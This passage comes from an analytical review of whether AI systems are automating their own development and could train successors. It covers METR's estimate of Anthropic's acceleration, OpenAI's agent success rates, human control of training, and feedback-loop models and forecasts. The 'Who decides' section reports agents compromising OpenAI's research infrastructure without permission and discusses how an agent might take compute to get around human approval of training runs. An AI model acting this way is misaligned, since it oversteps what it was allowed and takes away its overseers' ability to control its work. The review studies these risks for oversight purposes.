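| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

METR's figure based on benchmark scores uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this figure is higher than Haiku 5.5's because METR included models that Anthropic hasn't released.

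METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one and the contributions are additive, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Both findings could be right, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training runs growing any faster than before. Naam adds that, on the public record, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching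 up with the leading companies, which is usually easier than going first because others have already shown what is possible.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its analysis. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The real acceleration could be larger if automation spreads to more research tasks. In informal Slack polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, most of the individual gain would not have carried over to the development of the finished model, since the company as a whole sped up by a factor of about two.

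Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the redactions took out most of the evidence it had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

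METR seems to have been willing to contradict Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish says Anthropic will publish its own analysis of where it stands.

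How AI contributes matters more to the successor claim than whether the factor is 1.5 or 2. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to research and development mainly by assisting, not by working fully autonomously, although METR sees signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

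### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI has published more detail about individual tasks. In a report on 18 November 2026, it estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Two of the figures in this table come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an iXBT article, and the rest from OpenAI's own summary.

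| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The 35% success rate of OpenAI's agents at launching training runs is probably the most important of these figures for a system that is supposed to train its own successor. Launching a run inside a frontier laboratory involves much larger and more complicated systems than PostTrainBench or A-Evolve-Training. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

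OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve code for running finished models. If monitoring makes up a fifth of what researchers delegate, the overall rate is 36%. If it grows to three-fifths, the rate rises to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved. The overall rate could also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

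An agent also does much of the scoring. OpenAI said in its earlier report, from September, that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and that the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Research produces many uncertain outcomes, so the figures may describe tasks with clear outcomes better than the rest of the work.

The September report also found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents eventually completed. By then OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

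Naam thinks success rates like these are much less impressive than benchmark results. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how people measure task length, because a specialist at OpenAI may do in one hour what takes a good general programmer several. Naam acknowledges this but thinks the gap is too large for it to be the whole explanation.

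A failure matters less when someone is there to notice it. A researcher who gives an agent a half-day task loses little if the agent fails and gains half a day if it succeeds, so even a 46% success rate is very useful. A system with no people in it would have to catch its own failures. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and the agent got one attempt at each, it would complete all five about 2% of the time. Agents can retry, but only if they detect the failure, and TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

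OpenAI's researchers nevertheless find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time per day at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These choices were hypothetical, so the answers may overstate what researchers would really give up.

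Agents have had a less dramatic effect on OpenAI's models than on its researchers' daily work. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods overlap and the two organisations calculate the index separately, so the figures don't give a clean before-and-after comparison. But if agents had multiplied the pace of OpenAI's research several times over, we would expect a difference much larger than 17%.

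### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two of its models, something no benchmark can measure. For GPT-6 Astra, from September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. The models had helped put those ideas into practice.

Their answers for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, were a little different. According to Infobae's account of the report, pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

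This is among the most direct evidence on step 4 from inside a laboratory, because a training recipe consists largely of such ideas and of judgements about which to combine. The evidence is also fragile, because it depends on a few people's memories of conversations. It's often hard to say who had an idea first after two people have talked for an hour, and harder still when a person has been talking with a program that responds to everything. Most of the reported change from one model to the next is based on two researchers' accounts.

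Codex's suggestions may still have been valuable, because much of the field's progress comes from small modifications that make an existing idea work. Anthropic similarly argues in *When AI builds itself* that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

If that's right, agents could take over much of the work before they have good research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI's staff say their agents still lack it and sometimes produce poor work that someone has to check closely before scaling it up. One pre-training researcher believed their own judgement was still better than the agents', but had no confidence that this would last long.

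### Better scaffolds or better models

None of these reports distinguishes gains due to better scaffolds from gains due to better models. The companies improve both at once and mostly measure the combined result.

OpenAI's published success rates don show how much of the rise between March and October came from the new models its researchers got and how much from changes to Codex. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, it also added an experimental scaffold feature that lets the agent keep notes once a task has outgrown the amount of text the model can take in at one time, and search the earlier text (InfoQ, 2026). This feature could plausibly help with tasks that take several hours, but the rates don't separate its effect from that of Astra itself.

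OpenAI reports that agents complete computer-use tasks, such as filling in forms, 1.9 times as fast as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits both a more efficient model and an updated version of Codex, but doesn't say how much each contributed. OpenAI did isolate the effect of a scaffold on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles by changing only two settings, but it hasn't published a comparable test on its own research tasks.

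Anthropic's account contains a hint that scaffolds have mattered a great deal. The number of lines of code each engineer merged stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to rise in 2025, when Claude began running code instead of only suggesting it. Claude needs a scaffold to run code. But Anthropic also released better models that year, and a weaker model might not have been able to do much with the scaffold. The company links the next increase, in 2026, to models that work on their own for longer.

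METR's 80% figure covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't settle the matter either. AlphaEvolve is a partial exception because we know its scaffold had a specific effect on Gemini's training, but a single speed-up figure doesn't show how much better AlphaEvolve did than the same Gemini models would have done in a simpler loop.

The distinction matters for getting from the scaffold claim to the successor claim. If most of the acceleration comes from better models, better models are helping people build better models, and scaffolds play a supporting part. If much of it comes from scaffolds, it also matters who improved them. Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, which presumably includes some of the software around Claude, so it may already be doing a lot of the work on its own scaffold. Anthropic hasn't reported whether any such change made the same model better at research, which is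 what step 2 requires. OpenAI could test something similar by giving the March model a sample of the March tasks in the current version of Codex.

### Who decides

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found that several frontier laboratories say AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Laboratories keep their best systems private for months, so the second finding may not apply to those systems. But METR has since looked inside Anthropic and also found people in control of the research.

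OpenAI describes a similar division of labour, in which people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company's data on agent use fits this description. Between January and August 2026, the amount of text its agents produced grew in every category of work, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This suggests that researchers weren't asking agents to plan the company's research, although the evidence is weaker than it looks because a small amount of text can contain an important decision.

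The clearest evidence that people control training is that they have stopped it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and agents had no say in the shutdown or the pause.

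OpenAI intervened again on 7 August, restricting work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments after early evidence suggested that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%. The amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

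People could sharply reduce training on one model within days, but most of the freed computing power went straight into other experiments. Restricting a model is therefore a decision about compute as well as safety. A laboratory that restricts its most capable model may still make progress with its other models, and some of that progress may later help the restricted one.

The July shutdown also shows that people can use their authority to stop training only after they find out that something is wrong. OpenAI acted because agents had already done something that nobody had permitted. A system that took the computing power it needed without permission could get around step 6. None of the laboratories has reported an agent training a successor in this way, which would require far more resources than breaking into a computer system.

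A more gradual change could come from people relying on AI's work to make their decisions. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. The company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. Something similar could happen with training runs. An executive might approve a run based on code that one agent wrote, tests that another ran and a summary that a third prepared. The executive could still refuse, but would have less and less independent information for making that decision.

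Sarma and colleagues worry about this for security reasons. Research agents have the same access as trusted employees to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the next generation of AI systems. They also point out that laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish partial information about automation, and OpenAI's interviews begin to address the contribution of AI's ideas. Neither company's published figures show how much computing power its agents may use on experiments that no person chose.

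## Models and forecasts of the complete development loop

A laboratory may know that AI writes most of its code and that its models are improving twice as fast as before, but still not know whether the speed-up will sustain itself. It will do so only if each improvement helps produce the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Researchers have modeled this loop, and some have tried to estimate how strong it is.

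### A loop that loses part of its gain

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, follows an improvement around a whole laboratory, including its staff. Better AI makes research more productive. Part of that benefit survives until a new system is in use, and the new system then makes research more productive again. The model has five main quantities:

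- Capability, x, is how much cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of research tasks equally well.
- Recursive gain, a, is how much a small increase in x would raise research productivity if nothing were lost on the way.
- Operational closure, χ (chi), is the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives evaluation, training and deployment.
- The delay, τ (tau), is the time before an improvement returns as higher research productivity.
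- Frontier hardening, σ (a small sigma, unrelated to the scaffold's Σ), is how much the same increase in x lowers research productivity because the easier improvements have gone.

The loop amplifies small improvements if

χa / σ > 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advance would make research 20% more productive, but only half of this benefit survives, leaving a 10% gain. If the advance also makes further progress 12% harder, the ratio of the gain to the added difficulty is 10/12, or about 0.83. This is below 1, so the effect of the advance fades over later rounds.

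This condition doesn't depend on the laboratory's overall pace. Extra staff and chips speed up progress but, in the simplest version of the model, leave the ratio unchanged. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself, and a laboratory could cross the threshold without noticing. Once the ratio is above 1, the delay limits how fast a small lead can grow, because each trip around the loop multiplies the lead by at most that ratio. With a ratio of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 in a year, however many researchers the laboratory has.

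The condition also does not require autonomy, so a laboratory could meet it while people still direct the research. A laboratory full of people has high closure if they check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently. Closure is low, even in a fully autonomous system, if most of the system's output fails evaluation. The condition is therefore a version of step 5 for the whole laboratory.

A simple sum, which isn't part of Burtsev's model, illustrates why the threshold matters. It ignores the delay and assumes that every round's gain yields a further gain r times as large. If the first gain is 1, the total is

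1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r = 0.3 the total is about 1.4 times the first gain, and with r = 0.8 it is 5 times. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. When r is close to 1, a small change in r changes the total a lot. With an estimate of r = 0.8, give or take 0.2, the total could be anywhere from 2.5 times the first gain to infinity.

Feedback can speed up progress substantially even below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the ratio never reaches 1, yet feedback shortens the time to a first capability milestone from 24 years to about 21, and to a much harder one from 96 years to 74. He chose the scenarios' numbers to show different kinds of behaviour, and there are no direct estimates of a, χ or σ. The model also limits how far research can go with any one set of methods. As research nears that limit, σ rises and self-amplification stops until somebody finds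 a new approach.

### Where a scaffold gain enters

A respectable scaffold gain can become a small gain for the whole loop. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent edits its own scaffold and then needs 20% less time to write training code. If writing such code is a quarter of the work of developing a model, the laboratory saves 5% of the total work, which is the scaffold's contribution to a. If half of what the laboratory does with the saved time fails to improve the next model, χ is 0.5 and the gain falls to about 2.5%.

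The gain can disappear at each stage. In evaluation, it may hold only on the benchmark that guided the search, as happened with some of the self-editing coding agents. In training, a method that worked on small models may fail on a large one. After deployment, the new model may no longer make the mistakes the scaffold was correcting.

One advantage of scaffold changes is that an agent can use them immediately. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, and mention repeatedly improving the same model after training as a possible way to avoid the wait. In Burtsev's terms, a scaffold loop has a very short delay, but σ will also rise quickly if the fixed model has a low ceiling.

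Scaffolds are also easy to copy, so laboratories can build on one another's improvements. If each improvement at one of two identical laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other, neither laboratory could sustain the loop alone, but together they get 1.1 further improvements from each one. Burtsev shows that a research community can cross the threshold for sustaining the loop in this way while every member remains below it. A laboratory that keeps its best scaffold secret weakens this effect.

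### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a similar condition but try to fill in the numbers. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a speed-up that AI can drive without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms become more efficient relative to the growth in research effort
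- the rise in research effort, counting AI's contribution, for each unit of AI capability
- the rise in capability for each unit of algorithmic efficiency

An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year and assume that research effort has also tripled every year, so the first quantity is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the third, they measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

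The middle quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare the threshold with progress so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The highest estimate they use for the productivity gain since then is fourfold, from Anthropic's staff survey, or about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

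Anthropic thinks the fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. If research effort had only doubled, the 9% figure would fall to about 4% per point. However, the 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit of each new model was probably growing, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

The threshold is less certain than the figure of 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the required gain changes considerably when we put the others into their formula:

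| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pre-training at frontier scale) | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 13% |
| 10 times (all of training, a later estimate) | 7% |

With the last estimate, which they attribute to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a gain of 9% would be enough and the conclusion would reverse. But if research effort has grown faster than threefold, the threshold rises again. That is plausible for recent months, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in half a year. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself.

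Acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% of its possible efficiency and so can become at most twice as fast. If AI can improve only some parts of training, progress will speed up until the other parts limit it. This could plausibly happen with agents like AlphaEvolve, because they do best when a program can score every attempt.

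*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if AI kept improving as it has recently. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI can do more work but eventually has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, while if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks.

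Each kind of progress has a return that must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns are above 1 in 49% of his simulations. That share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest, so better data on this trend would change the answer more than anything else. The running cost of scaffolds is therefore important too, because a scaffold that solves more tasks by making many attempts at each adds to capability but may reduce efficiency.

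### Does compute limit what more agents can add?

Tadepalli's model covers the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments. This omission matters a lot because the number of AI researchers could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model produces about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than current systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. Without new chips, however, they would have to share roughly the experimental compute that a few thousand people use now.

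Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how four companies divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how readily a company replaces one input with the other when their relative prices change. Extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but they are almost useless without more compute for experiments if it is near 0.

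Whitfill and Wu got both answers from the same data. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured research compute directly, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

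Neither estimate is reliable, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An error in the ratio matters little if the true ratio was constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

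Another argument for a compute limit is that some methods only work well in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Agents could then discover better algorithms that bring no benefit until the laboratory buys more chips. However, researchers may have found so many methods that depend on scale only because they were scaling up, and might find methods that don't need larger runs if compute stopped growing.

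The most detailed case against an early compute limit is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts from a standard economic formula in which a parameter ρ (rho) describes how well labour can replace compute. When ρ is negative, unlimited labour with fixed compute can speed up progress only to a certain maximum. If the two inputs have equal weight, this maximum is

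2^(1/|ρ|)

In manufacturing, one estimate of ρ is about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to about six times its current speed. With ρ = −0.2, the limit would be 32 times. Forethought considers a limit below ten times implausible and thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, test ideas on smaller models and optimise every part of the process, and few of these have an equivalent in a factory. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. In that case, compute might not slow progress much until the AI workforce was many thousands of times larger than today's human workforce.

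Forethought responds to the argument about large experiments by noting that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer experiments at the largest scale than it could ten years ago. The number has fallen because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the compute limit. It is weaker evidence against a moderate version, because a few leading laboratories now have a much larger share of the world's chips, so the number of large experiments each can run may not have fallen.

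Both sides' arguments depend on whether small experiments predict results at large scale, which Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies as a key point of disagreement. Epoch AI calls the argument for a compute limit suggestive but its evidence shaky. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Laboratories could produce such evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

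For current agents, the quality of the experiments seems to matter more than GPU speed. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers reran eight projects on much faster GPUs, and an automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to weak experiment design. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that agents spent 52% of their GPU time on necessary work and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the rest. A scaffold that removed all this waste would nearly double the useful work from the same chips, but a laboratory could make that gain only once. The *ComputeWise* researchers kept the study's nine tasks because agents persistently wasted time on them, and they replayed recorded runs on a simulated GPU, so the real waste is probably smaller.

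### Scaffold gains measured in training compute

These models can also account for scaffolds by estimating how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount, which researchers call the compute-equivalent gain. Chan and colleagues cite an early paper on such improvements, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), in which Tom Davidson and three co-authors reach the conclusion given in the title. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates of the return to AI research still leave out better scaffolds and post-training, so the true return may be higher.

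The figures Cunningham and colleagues use allow a rough conversion from capability gains to training compute. If 2.7 times as much training compute adds 6.5 points on the capabilities index, a scaffold that raised an agent's score by five points would have the same effect as about 2.2 times as much compute. On PostTrainBench, TrainExplorer added slightly less than a new version of the model did, which gives a similar conversion with model versions as the unit.

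Such a figure shows only that two systems get the same score, not that a scaffold can substitute for a training run. Extra training compute usually improves a model at many things, while a scaffold may help with one kind of task and do nothing for another. The compute equivalent of a scaffold would therefore differ between benchmarks, and for several of the self-editing coding agents it would be close to zero outside the benchmark used in the search.

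The conversion also doesn't show whether the agent can train a model. An agent whose scaffold gives a gain equivalent to 2.2 times the compute still uses the same model, and it hasn't chosen any data, launched a training run or produced new weights. The equivalent is relevant to steps 3 and 4 only if the benchmark tests model training, and then only for training of the kind and scale tested. Finally, the gain may shrink when the laboratory trains a larger model, because that model may need less help from the scaffold.

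### Forecasts and target dates

Jack Clark of Anthropic has made a forecast very close to the successor claim. According to Cunningham and colleagues, in May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that a system that "could autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. Because of the word "could", a system that had the ability but never received permission to use it would count, so the forecast could come true without step 6 being satisfied. It also requires only one successor, so it could come true even if the loop then faded away.

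In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target shows what OpenAI is trying to do, but not how likely it is to succeed. An automated researcher could also do most of a scientist's job while people still chose the research programme and approved training runs, which would fall short of AI systems training successor models themselves.

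Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include Clark and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, give a similar date for a different achievement. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do research and development projects lasting months by mid-2028. The main basis is METR's time horizon, which they say has doubled about every three months since 2024. Tadepalli gives a range of four to seven months for the doubling time, and the difference is important over two years. If we start from the 11.3 hours that METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 when it counted cheating as failure, the extrapolation gives:

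| Doubling time | Task length in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work |
| 4 months | about 720 hours, or four months |
| 7 months | about 120 hours, or three weeks |

METR doesn't consider the starting figure robust, and a model would still fail about half the tasks of these lengths. The tasks also have clear outcomes, and the independent research tests suggest that an agent could complete months of such work and still be poor at deciding what to investigate.

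Using historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill, Chan and colleagues also calculate that if AI research became fully automated, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. This assumes that nothing else, such as compute, limits progress. In two of the three research fields behind the estimate, the uncertainty range also includes values at which progress would slow down.

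More sceptical forecasts mostly concern other events. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and skilled general forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. A laboratory directed by people could achieve that acceleration. Forethought put the chance of a software-driven explosion at 10–40%, without a date, and defined it as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware. An AI system could train its own successor without causing growth close to that rate.

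Experts surveyed about human-level AI give later dates. Burtsev cites a survey in which 205 experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives at all, and a quarter of them expected it by 2039. This doesn't directly contradict Clark, since AI could automate AI research well before most other work, as Chan and colleagues expect. But anyone who accepts both dates has to believe that AI systems would spend two decades doing research and building their own successors before AI could do everything else. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, say that acceleration could continue but that nobody knows at what point obstacles would begin to slow it.

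Experiments with self-editing agents contribute almost nothing to these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues rely on benchmark scores and a staff survey, and both Tadepalli and the mid-2028 extrapolation use METR's time horizons. Scaffolds affect all of these measurements, because models run inside a scaffold both during tests and when staff use them. But none of the calculations includes a term for an agent improving its own scaffold. To add one, researchers would first have to measure how much an agent's changes to its scaffold help the same model do AI research.
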